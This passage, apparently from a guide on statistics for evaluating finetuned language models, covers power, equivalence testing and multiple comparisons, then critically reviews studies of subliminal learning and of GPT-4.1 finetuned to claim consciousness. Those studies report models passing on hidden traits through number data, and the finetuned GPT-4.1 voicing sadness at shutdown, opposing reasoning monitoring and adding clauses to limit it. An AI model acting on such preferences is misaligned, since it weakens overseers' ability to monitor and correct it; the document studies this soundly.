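Individual questions can move by much more or less than the average of 8 points, and some can move the other way. If the changes across the company's 40 questions follow a bell curve, about 12 will show a fall. Some of those falls will be noise, since sampling alone gives each question's change a standard error of nearly 8 points. But with a standard deviation of 12 points in the true changes, about ten questions will really have moved toward the technical task.

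The company should plot the 40 changes as dots with error bars, from largest to smallest. A question that rose by 68 points would add 1.7 points to the average by itself, so someone should check its replies for scoring errors. If the largest changes all involve poetry, "prefers creative tasks" is too broad a description. The company would need new questions to test whether the change is limited to poetry, because patterns are easy to find in 40 noisy results. Even with no true changes, testing each question separately at the 5% level would produce about two false alarms.

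A similar plot of the six wordings would show the average rise shrinking from 18 points under the formal template to 0 under the casual one. Each of these averages has a standard error of about 4 points across questions. The formal template also sounds the most like a support agent, so part of the 8-point rise may be a response to that style of language.

Wang displays question-level results as a heatmap, with a row for each question and a column for each model. The company could instead use a column for each wording and colour each cell by the size of the change. An unusual question would then show up as a bright row, and an unusual wording as a bright column. A single cell is weak evidence because it compares only ten replies with ten others and has a standard error of about 19 points.

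## Deciding how much data is needed, and when "no change" can be claimed

Before paying for 2,400 replies per model, the company should work out how small a change its test could detect. Kaplan reports this as the smallest true change that a two-sided test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time. This minimum detectable change is 2.8 standard errors, or 6.9 points given the company's standard error of 2.46 points.

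The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured change is significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, noise would push half of all measurements below that threshold. Adding 0.84 standard errors to the true change puts 80% of measurements above it. To be detected 90% of the time, a change has to be 1.16 times as large as one detected 80% of the time, or 8.0 points for the company. For 95%, it has to be 1.29 times as large, or 8.9 points. Kaplan suggests that anyone more worried about missing an unsafe model than about raising a false alarm should plan for one of these higher rates.

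A test sometimes detects smaller changes too. If the content of the transcripts truly adds 4 points, the company's design would find a significant difference from the control about 37% of the time.

### From a target change to a number of questions

Miller gives a formula for planning a test:

number of questions = 2.8² × (q + s₁ ÷ K + s₂ ÷ K) ÷ (change to detect)²

Here q is the variance of the true change across questions, s₁ and s₂ are the sampling variances of one reply from each model, and K is the number of replies each model gives to each question. Because the formula squares the change, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

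In Miller's example, a test has 198 questions, q is 1/9 and both sampling variances are 1/6. The minimum detectable change is 13.2 points with one reply per question and 7.5 with ten. An unlimited number of replies would only lower it to 6.6, because the rest of the noise comes from the choice of questions.

The 1/9 comes from the slip described in the previous section. The correct value under the same assumptions is 1/12, which changes the two results to about 12.9 and 6.8 points. The correction matters more for another of Miller's estimates, that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no sampling noise. The corrected number is 727, so the advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is somewhat stricter than the example requires.

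With six wordings and ten replies per wording, the company has a variance of 0.0242 per question. To detect a 4-point change, it would need 7.84 × 0.0242 ÷ 0.04², or about 119 questions, three times as many as it has.

### Getting the variances from a pilot

The variances in the formula are unknown until some data has been collected. Miller recommends estimating them from earlier results with many replies per question. The company could instead run a pilot with ten of its questions in all six wordings, drawing five replies to each wording from each model, for a total of 300 replies per model.

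It then separates the sources of noise by subtraction, as in the previous section. Subtraction matters more in a pilot because each average uses fewer replies. With five replies per wording, the changes under different wordings of one question have a variance of about 0.0225 + 0.36 ÷ 5 = 0.0945, more than four times the true wording variance of 0.0225. Without the subtraction, the company would write far more wordings than it needs. Wang tested a similar correction on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with five replies to each. Without the correction, estimates of the variance between questions were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

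The pilot has to include a finetuned model. Two sets of replies from the starting model differ only by sampling noise, so estimating from them would give a standard error of 1.2 points for the full test, half the real figure. If the finetuned model doesn't exist yet, the pilot can use an earlier finetune on similar data.

A pilot with ten questions estimates the variance per question only roughly. The true variance could be anywhere from half to three times the estimate, and the number of questions needed changes in proportion. A pilot is more useful for deciding what to add to the design. In Messing's simulations, projections based on estimated variances always identified the most effective design change under the default assumptions.

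Wang also gives a rule that needs no pilot. With one reply per question, the variance of the difference between two models is about p × (1 − p), where p is the average score. For the company, this gives 0.25, which is too low because its three variances add up to 0.40. The rule fits tests on which models get many questions almost always right or wrong, but the company chose questions on which its model is undecided, and those are noisier.

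### Ways to spend 2,400 replies

The company can divide the same number of replies in many ways. This table uses the variances from the previous section and assumes for now that each question has its own wordings.

| Questions | Wordings of each | Replies to each wording | Standard error | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,400 | 19.2 points | 53.9 points |
| 40 | 1 | 60 | 3.27 | 9.2 |
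| 40 | 6 | 10 | 2.46 | 6.9 |
| 240 | 1 | 10 | 1.74 | 4.9 |
| 240 | 10 | 1 | 1.48 | 4.1 |

The design in the top row would measure the change on one prompt to within a few points but reveal almost nothing about creative and technical tasks in general. The third and fourth designs both use 240 prompts with ten replies each, but the fourth is more precise because each of its prompts uses a different pair of tasks.

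Adding new questions helps average out all three sources of noise. New wordings of old questions don't reduce the question effects, and repeated prompts reduce only the sampling noise. For a fixed number of replies, the company should therefore use as many questions as it can, then as many wordings, and repeat prompts only if it has replies left.

Good questions are much harder to produce than replies, though, because someone has to think of two comparable tasks, check both descriptions and pilot the question. Padding the list with similar questions doesn't help either. If 100 of the 240 questions compare a poem with a script, their results will tend to shift together, and the test will be less precise than the table suggests.

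When questions are expensive, more replies to each make sense. With six wordings, the most precise design for a given budget uses

replies per question = √(r × 0.36 ÷ 0.018)

where r is the cost of one question divided by the cost of one reply from each model, 0.36 is the sampling variance, and 0.018 is the variance that remains with unlimited replies. If a question costs as much as 100 pairs of replies, the best number is about 45, not far from the company's 60. If it costs as much as ten pairs, the best number is 14.

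The advantage of 240 questions shrinks if they share templates. Using one template for all 240 would raise the standard error from 1.74 to 5.3 points. Using each of the six templates for 40 questions would lower it to 2.7, compared with 3.2 for the company's present design. With only one reply per wording, the company would also have to alternate the order of the options across questions.

### Why the published advice differs

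Wang recommends averaging more replies to each question, Messing finds that repeats add almost nothing, and Kaplan recommends asking more questions. Each conclusion follows from the variances in the data it is based on.

Wang compared pairs of models on existing tests, which have a fixed number of questions. Most of the noise left after pairing came from sampling. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one reply per question. Pairing alone or averaging many replies alone reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

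Messing estimated models' scores rather than changes in them, so differences in difficulty between questions didn't cancel. On MMLU, these differences made up about 80% of the variance. A model that knows an answer will usually give it every time, so asking again adds little. For the same total number of replies, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design based on the estimated variances. This is roughly as expected, because asking three times leaves room for only a third as many questions, which increases the error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, if the extra replies add nothing.

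Sampling noise's share of the variance also depends on how much averaging has been done. Messing notes that in the safety test, noise between repeats was large for individual items but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the final average. In the company's data, sampling noise makes up 91% of the variance when one reply from each model is compared, but only 25% when averages of 2,400 replies are compared.

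Kaplan compared adding questions with improving the scorer, and left out adding replies. For single replies, the models' randomness caused 73% to 96% of the variability. More replies to the same questions would also have reduced this noise, though how much this would have helped depends on how far finetuning moved the answers. In the comparison where Qwen showed no detectable change with reasoning on, nearly all the noise came from sampling, so extra replies would have been almost as useful as extra questions.

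When fully harmful training cut Qwen's aligned answers by 43 points with reasoning off, however, the fall was much larger on some questions than on others. This made the variance three times what it would have been with independent replies. A rough calculation from Kaplan's figures suggests that collecting unlimited replies to the same prompts would have reduced the standard error by only about 13%.

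So a company with a fixed list of questions should follow Wang and sample more replies to each question, at least until sampling noise is small compared with the differences between questions. A company that can still add questions should focus on writing more of them.

### How much 30 questions can detect

Kaplan measured how often a model turned down resources it didn't need, using 30 questions in six wordings with two replies to each. The smallest change this test could detect was roughly 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. It was most sensitive for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time and so varied little, and least sensitive for Llama, which gave it about 63% of the time. Detecting a 5-point change in the noisier models would have required 50 to 140 questions. For the test of harmful requests, which used 35 questions in one wording each, the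 smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

Rare behaviour needs far more data, because the changes of interest are so small. To tell a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power, the same formula gives

2.8² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,000 independent replies per model

That many replies would contain about 16 misaligned answers from one model and 36 from the other. If related replies triple the variance, as in the Qwen comparison above, the number of replies needed rises to about 12,000. Kaplan points out that the evaluation by Betley and colleagues had only eight questions, so it had eight independent units however many replies they collected.

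### Why "not significant" does not mean "unchanged"

The finetuned model's preference for creative tasks was 3 points higher than the control's, with a 95% interval of −1.8 to 7.8. The difference isn't significant, but the company can't say that the content of the transcripts had no effect, because the data are also compatible with a rise of 7 points. Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often make the mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent.

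In Kaplan's series of doses, Qwen's fall at the 25% dose wasn't significant with reasoning off, so someone who tested only that dose might have called it safe. But the much larger falls at higher doses suggest that the small fall was real.

*Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) explains that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the entire population. Researchers can only show that the difference is too small to matter. They first choose the smallest change they would care about, say 5 points in either direction. Then they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of 5 points or more and one to rule out a fall of 5 points or more. If both tests succeed, they can call the models equivalent within 5 points.

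A simpler way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. If it does, both tests succeed. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate on its own side. For the company's comparison with the control, the interval is 3 ± 1.645 × 2.46, or −1.0 to 7.0. It extends above 5, so the company can't claim equivalence within 5 points.

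Significance and equivalence are separate questions, and all four combinations can occur:

| Change | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2.46 | 3.2 to 12.8 | 4.0 to 12.0 | Yes | No |
| 3.0 | 2.46 | −1.8 to 7.8 | −1.0 to 7.0 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 1.48 | −2.4 to 3.4 | −1.9 to 2.9 | No | Yes |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 0.9 to 4.1 | Yes | Yes |

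The company should report the second row as inconclusive. The last row shows a real change that is too small to matter. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, allows for this possibility in its analysis. Such results become more common as tests get larger. Wang gives the example of two models that are right 60% and 61% of the time on every question. With enough replies, this difference will always be statistically significant, so researchers need a separate standard for how large a difference matters.

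Showing that nothing important changed can take more data than the company has. Suppose the true average difference from the control is zero, but results on individual questions still shift as much as before. The company's 40-question design would then show equivalence within 5 points only about 30% of the time. The design with 240 questions and ten wordings would show it about 92% of the time, if each question had its own wordings.

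### Fixing the bound beforehand

The company has to choose its bound before it sees the results. Otherwise, after seeing an interval of −1.0 to 7.0, it could decide that only changes above 8 points matter and claim that the models are equivalent.

The choice should depend on what a change would mean in practice. In studies of back pain, researchers use a difference of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale because patients start to report feeling slightly better at that point. The company could ask how large a shift in the preference would lead it to change the training data or delay the release.

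Researchers repeating an earlier study can also set the bound at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited* used this rule in an attempt to replicate an experiment on electrical brain stimulation. If the true effect is smaller than this bound, the original study was too small to provide convincing evidence of it. For a study with the company's standard error of 2.46 points, the bound would be about 3.7 points.

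Kaplan reports the equivalence bound itself, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval:

| Comparison | Change | 90% interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning: 75% harmful advice vs. control | −1.2 | −2.9 to 0.9 | 2.9 points |
| Llama: prudent financial advice vs. correct medical advice | −1.4 | −6.4 to 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama: correct medical advice vs. unmodified model | −2.2 | −8.6 to 4.2 | 8.6 |
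| Qwen without reasoning: 25% harmful advice vs. control | −4.7 | −9.2 to 0.3 | 9.2 |

The changes in the top two rows are almost the same size, but only the data in the first row rule out a 5-point change. That result is less certain than the 2.9-point bound suggests, because the bound doesn't account for the differences between server instances described earlier.

Kaplan used 5 points as the threshold for "no effect" when planning the experiments, but acknowledges that he didn't formally fix it before the measurements and that he calculated the bounds afterwards. Publishing the bounds limits the harm, because readers can compare them with their own threshold. Committing to a threshold in advance would still have been better.

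### Testing many preferences at once

The company may also want to know whether finetuning changed other preferences, such as short tasks over long ones. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the company tests 20 unrelated preferences at the 5% level and none has changed, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant "change".

Two common corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05 ÷ m, the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before that point count as significant, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the p-value in position k with 0.05 × k ÷ m, finds the largest p-value that passes, and counts it and every smaller one as significant. This limits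 the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%.

| Preference | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative over technical tasks | 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| Short over long tasks | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Familiar over new tasks | 0.018 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Working alone over working with the user | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| Words over numbers | 0.200 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

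Without correction, four of these changes are significant. Three remain significant with the Benjamini-Hochberg method and two with Holm's method. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search, where a false lead only means running an unnecessary follow-up test. Holm's method is safer when the company will act on each result.

Either correction has to cover every test the company ran, including those it leaves out of its report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published MMLU scores for nine models. Ranking them involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, though a rough calculation suggests that all three would have passed an uncorrected test. Chandrahas had only total scores, and a paired analysis of individual questions might have separated more models.

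Corrections reduce false alarms, but the effects that pass may still be overestimated. Noise has usually exaggerated the largest of several estimates, so some shrinkage on new questions is normal. If seven preferences all truly rose by 5 points and each estimate had a standard error of 6, the largest estimate would average about 13. In Kaplan's preliminary run, a harmful finetune produced no detectable change in the average over seven kinds of behaviour. The 18-point fall described earlier was one of the two clearest shifts among the seven, and it shrank to 12 on new questions. Its preliminary interval ran from about 7 to 30 points, so we can't tell how much of that shrinkage was due to selection.

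The same thing happens with a single preference if the company reports it only when it is significant. Suppose the content of the transcripts truly adds 4 points. With a standard error of 2.46, an estimate has to reach 4.8 to be significant, so every significant estimate of a rise will be too high, and the average one will be about 6.5. If the company first noticed a change by searching through results, it should write new questions and report the size of the change it measures on those.

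## Two published studies of changed preferences, checked step by step

Two recent lines of research report that language models gained preferences that weren't in their finetuning data. In one, models finetuned only on number sequences began to name a particular animal as their favourite. In the other, a model finetuned to say that it is conscious also began to express sadness about being shut down. Some of these effects are too large for sampling noise to explain, but other possible explanations, such as prompt wording, still need checking.

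### A favourite animal passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the first effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in 2026. The experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a system prompt telling it to love an animal, such as owls, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
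3. The researchers finetune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the teacher's system prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal in one word and count how often it names the teacher's.

The control is a second student, trained in the same way on numbers from a model without the animal prompt. Cloud and colleagues also plotted results for students whose teachers were prompted to love a different animal. This comparison tests whether numbers generated under any animal-loving prompt affect students' answers about animals in general. These students' results were close to zero for all but one or two animals.

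Researchers can no longer repeat the main experiments because the OpenAI service used to finetune the GPT-4.1 models has closed. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the animal experiment on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-4B, and added a third, Ministral 8B. They used ten animals and trained each student on 10,000 number sequences, five times with different seeds. Each student answered 50 wordings 100 times at temperature 1, giving 5,000 replies. In the company's test, these would count as one question in 50 wordings.

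The replication found the same general result in Qwen. Before finetuning, Qwen named the dragon more often than in the original study, and finetuning raised that rate by more percentage points. The effects for eagle, panda and phoenix were also slightly larger. The effect was smaller in Gemma than in Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

The researchers also tested actors and politicians. Qwen's control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of replies, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The control refused 20% to 25% of the questions about politicians, so even if every refusal had become "Trump", that would explain at most 25 points of the rise.

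Van der Weijden and colleagues report effects as log-odds ratios, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the student's odds of naming the target and the control's. The log-odds ratio for Trump is about 8.6. As they acknowledge, this measure depends heavily on the baseline. A rise from 0.06% to 1% gives a log-odds ratio of 2.8, while a rise from 50% to 78% gives only 1.3. They found that preferences for politicians pass to the student more strongly than preferences for animals, but this may partly reflect the politicians' lower starting rates.

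Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, the opposite of the expected effect. This may be partly because the form of their answers changed. A judge model classified about 99% of the control's replies about animals as valid, but only about 50% of the replies from students of animal-loving teachers. If 10% of valid answers were "elephant" in both groups, "elephant" would make up 9.9% of all replies from the control but only 5% from the students.

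*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. Many of the student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal when given everyday requests such as "Tell me a short story." A test that counts only one-word answers would miss most of the effect in these students.

Counting words can also miss some answers and wrongly include others. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that students of wolf-loving teachers often name the wolverine, which a search for "wolf" doesn't count. A search for "dragon" also counts "dragonfly", another of the ten animals in the replication, unless it is limited to whole words, as Feng and colleagues' search was.

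### What the animal experiments rule out

With 5,000 replies, sampling noise adds less than 1 point of error to each student's score. The control rules out a general effect of training on numbers, and the identical wordings rule out a change in the prompt. The filter makes it unlikely that the training data mention the animal. The numbers also look ordinary. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

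The error bars, however, reflect only variation from the training seed, because all five students in each group learned from the same dataset. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the numbers matters much more than the training seed, so they generated six datasets for most experiments. Each animal in the replication had its own dataset, so the claim that the effect occurs across many animals still holds. But a difference between two animals could come from chance in generating one animal's numbers.

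Readers also can't compare the error bars between papers by eye. If repeated runs had the same standard deviation in every study, the replication's 95% intervals, based on five runs and the t distribution, would extend 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the average. The bands in Nief and colleagues' main figure, which use 1.96 standard errors from six runs, would extend 0.80. Feng and colleagues plot single standard errors in several of their figures, and with three runs these would extend 0.58.

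As with the students of Tang and colleagues, a change in vocabulary could be mistaken for a preference, and either one could put cats in a student's stories. Nief and colleagues quote a student that replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", which suggests that more than one word had changed. Asking which animal the student likes least would be a better check, because a student that had only become more likely to write "cat" would also give that answer to this question.

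### The same student under different system prompts

Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained students of a teacher that preferred wolves with this prompt, an empty one, or one that identifies the model as ChatGPT. They then tested each student under all three prompts. The table shows how often the students named the wolf at one common training setting.

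| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| Empty | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

Students trained with the ChatGPT system prompt named the wolf in 98% of replies when tested with that prompt and in 1% when tested with the Qwen prompt. Someone who ran only one of these tests would have concluded either that the preference was overwhelming or that it didn't exist. Asking the question in 50 different wordings doesn't prevent this error, because all 50 follow the same system prompt.

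The table also shows why each system prompt needs its own baseline. Nief and colleagues give a single baseline of 8.9% for the wolf. But when the training and test prompts differ, the result depends mostly on the test prompt, at about 1% under the Qwen prompt, 13% under the empty prompt and 18% under the ChatGPT prompt. The starting model's results may well vary with the prompt in a similar way. If so, the 18.8% for the Qwen-trained students would not be evidence of a learned preference, even though it is more than twice the stated baseline. To check this, researchers would have to test the starting model and a control student under all three prompts.

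Apparently trivial changes to the prompt also affected the rate. It rose from 20.8% to 65.6% when the prompt in both training and testing called the model Claude instead of Qwen. It was 10.2% when a few sentences of nonsense replaced a normal prompt.

Nief and colleagues traced this dependence to particular words. They had trained their students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them:

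new weights = original weights + (α ÷ r) × B × A

Here B and A are two narrow tables of numbers that the training adjusts, the rank r sets how narrow they are, and α controls the size of the correction. Because the correction is separate, researchers can switch it on or off for each token of the prompt. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere else produced very little, so the training had attached much of the new behaviour to the model's name.

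If every support transcript in the company's training data begins with the assistant's system prompt, a changed preference may likewise appear only under that prompt. The planned test with and without the prompt would detect this.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Nief and colleagues make a stronger claim in their title, that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak or absent at very low and very high ones. With the Qwen prompt, the rate for the wolf was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. Full finetuning, which adjusts all the original weights, produced no effect.

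Feng and colleagues dispute this. The earlier comparison used the same learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) at every rank, but low ranks need a much larger one. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully finetuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full finetuning also produced a strong effect.

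This is good evidence that the effect doesn't require LoRA, but the 87% is not a typical result. At each rank, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, after excluding those that made the students' writing incoherent. Choosing the strongest of several results favours lucky runs. They also examined the trend with learning rates chosen by how well the students predicted new number sequences, which is fairer because it doesn't depend on the preference. They drew only 20 replies to each wording, but that is enough to detect a gap of 84 points. They kept the model's default top-p setting, which can exaggerate percentages that are already high.

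Their results leave the dependence on system prompts untouched, because they tested every student under the default prompt it had seen in training.

If a model doesn't show the effect, that is also weak evidence that it is immune. Hu and colleagues added meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, and in a separate experiment trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in models that had not shown it under the standard method. Ministral's near-zero result therefore applies to the replication's training settings, and other settings might give a different result.

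### Teaching GPT-4.1 to say it is conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies having feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned it on 600 short examples in which the assistant says that it is conscious and has emotions, while still describing itself as an AI. They take no position on whether any model is conscious. To see whether learning to make this claim would also change the model's other preferences, they tested 20 that the training examples didn't cover, such as views on shutdown, moral status and the monitoring of a model's reasoning.

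The study used single questions and longer conversations in which an automated auditor played a human user. After finetuning, GPT-4.1 sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also said it wanted lasting memory and more independence, and didn't want people to monitor its reasoning. The study found no clear change in the model's wish for a physical body or its attitude to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

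Some of its actions changed too. When the simulated user asked for contributions to a proposal on monitoring AI reasoning, the model sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. It did so openly and only when invited, and it remained helpful on tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences.

The researchers compared this model with several others:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 finetuned to say it runs on a toaster | No significant difference from the unmodified model |
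| GPT-4.1 with a system prompt to act as if conscious | Mostly the same directions as the conscious finetune, but much stronger |
| Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 finetuned to say they are conscious | Same directions as GPT-4.1, but weaker |
| Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 without finetuning | A similar pattern of preferences to the finetuned GPT-4.1 |

Another control model was trained to output short answers, in the same format, stating that it was not conscious. A model trained to state that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one trained to state that it was a conscious AI.

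The toaster model's results make it unlikely that training GPT-4.1 to make just any odd claim about itself, or training it further on short answers, would have shifted its preferences. Equivalence bounds for the 20 preferences would show how large an effect the toaster training could have had without the test detecting it.

The much stronger effect of the system prompt is harder to interpret. It shows that GPT-4.1 could already produce these preferences when told to play a conscious AI, so the finetuned model may have learned to play the same part without being told. A before-and-after test measures the change in stated preferences whether or not the model is playing a part. Chua and colleagues acknowledge the role-playing explanation but do not settle whether it is correct.

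Scorer errors may also have contributed. The finetuned GPT-4.1 expressed empathy toward people more often, so a scorer could mistake its warmer tone for a stronger wish. Hand-labelling a sample of replies from the conscious and toaster models would show whether this happened. Chua and colleagues relied on alignment tests. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), which reports a related experiment with finetuning on text about autonomy and self-preservation, adds standard tests of general ability. The ability tests help show whether training has damaged a model in ways that could also affect its answers about preferences.

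### Commenters' objections and the follow-up runs

Chua and colleagues also presented their study on the forum LessWrong, where readers raised objections that apply to many studies of this kind. One commenter doubted that six observations could support a 95% interval, and pointed out that the unmodified model's scores had no error bars, although the automated conversations vary from run to run.

Six runs are enough for a confidence interval if the multiplier is raised from 1.96 to 2.57, but the second complaint is more serious. Suppose single runs have the same standard deviation for both models. The average of six finetuned runs then has a standard error of 0.41 standard deviations, but the difference between that average and a single run of the unmodified model has a standard error of 1.08. Running the unmodified model six times too would reduce this to 0.58.

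The same commenter thought that the training answers didn't sound like anything an AI would write, and that the preferences might have spread so widely only because the text was foreign to the model. Chua replied that the toaster answers were foreign in the same way and had produced no significant change. He then ran the experiment the commenter had suggested, using answers the model itself had written, and the effect became stronger with the same number of examples and the same training settings.

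This result shows that a model's own text can also produce the effect. The new answers had a stronger effect, but they were also longer and said more about consciousness and emotions, which Chua considers the likely reason. The result therefore doesn't show that a model's own text works better than other text. A fair comparison would match the two sets of answers for length and content.

The new training data could also pass on preferences through a hidden signal, as happened in the animal experiments. The commenter had proposed using a system prompt to make the model answer as a conscious AI, then training a copy on those answers without the prompt. A teacher passes on its favourite animal in the same way. A filter can remove any answer that mentions shutdown or monitoring, but it would not necessarily remove a hidden signal. The commenter guessed that any effect from such a signal would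 be small. Someone could test this by having the prompted model write number sequences, training a student on them, and measuring the same 20 preferences.

Another objection was that the training might have made GPT-4.1 more likely to report feelings and wishes of every kind. The toaster control can't rule this out, because a model that says it runs on a toaster isn't reporting a feeling. The wish for a body didn't clearly change, which is modest evidence against the objection, since a general tendency to report wishes should have affected that one too. A better control would train the model to report harmless likes and dislikes, such as those about colours or music, while still denying that it is conscious. If that model also objected to being shut down, claiming to be conscious would not be necessary for the effect.

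The changes in the model's actions are also evidence that finetuning did more than make it willing to talk about feelings, but this evidence comes mainly from GPT-4.1. The commenter noted that finetuned DeepSeek showed almost no effect in most of the longer conversations about AI safety research. Chua said this kind of experiment tends to give weaker results on the Qwen and DeepSeek models.

Another commenter argued that the preferences weren't new. He asked the unmodified GPT-4.1 to rate, from −5 to 5, how bad or good 20 kinds of treatment would be for an AI that was certainly conscious. It rated permanent deletion of the AI's weights at −4, greater autonomy at 4 and red-teaming at 0. Across the 20 items, these ratings correlated at 0.77 with the finetuning study's results. On this view, GPT-4.1 already had opinions about how people should treat conscious AIs, and finetuning only led it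 to apply them to itself.

The commenter called this a low-effort experiment, since it used one prompt and one answer. With only 20 items, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.50 to 0.90, and that doesn't include variation from other wordings or repeated answers. Even so, the explanation is plausible, and Chua accepted much of it. He said that "new" meant only that the unmodified GPT-4.1 didn't express these preferences, and that they could reasonably come from its original training data. But he pointed to differences between models that the explanation would have to account for, such as Claude Opus 4.0 talking less about wanting autonomy than the finetuned GPT-4.1 does.

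### One narrow preference or twenty broad ones

The animal studies used all their replies to measure a single preference, which makes their estimates precise. Suppose a researcher can collect 5,000 replies from each model, and a model gives the answer of interest about half the time. With one preference, the researcher could detect a change of about 3 points despite sampling noise. With 20 preferences, there would be only 250 replies for each, and the smallest detectable change would rise to about 13 points. If only one of the 20 had changed, it would have to move by about 17 points to pass Holm's correction reliably. The researcher could therefore detect shifts like the largest ones in the animal studies, but not an effect as small as the company's 4 points.

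Testing many preferences gives a better idea of what has changed. A student that names the wolf more often could have learned a preference, a word or a response to its own name, and more replies to the same question won't show which. In the consciousness study, comparing the preferences that changed with those that didn't helps to separate a specific change from a general readiness to express wishes. However, longer replies need more interpretation. Anyone can check a reply for the word "wolf", but two careful readers may disagree about whether "I'd find that a little sad" expresses a preference against being shut down.

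Both lines of work also depend heavily on GPT-4.1, which showed the larger effect in the consciousness study and more consistent effects in the animal studies. Other researchers can no longer finetune GPT-4.1, so they can check the published replies and analyses but cannot repeat the finetuning. They can repeat the full experiments on the open models, but the effects there are weaker or less consistent. Chua said he would release the weights of the open models and their controls so others could test them with new wordings and system prompts.

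A follow-up on those models could test the same 20 preferences with fixed answer choices, as the animal studies did. For shutdown, researchers could ask whether the model would rather keep running or be switched off, using several wordings and both orders of the options, and add "no preference" in a second version. The unmodified model, the toaster model and the conscious model would all answer under each system prompt. The longer conversations could then separately test whether the models act on what they say.
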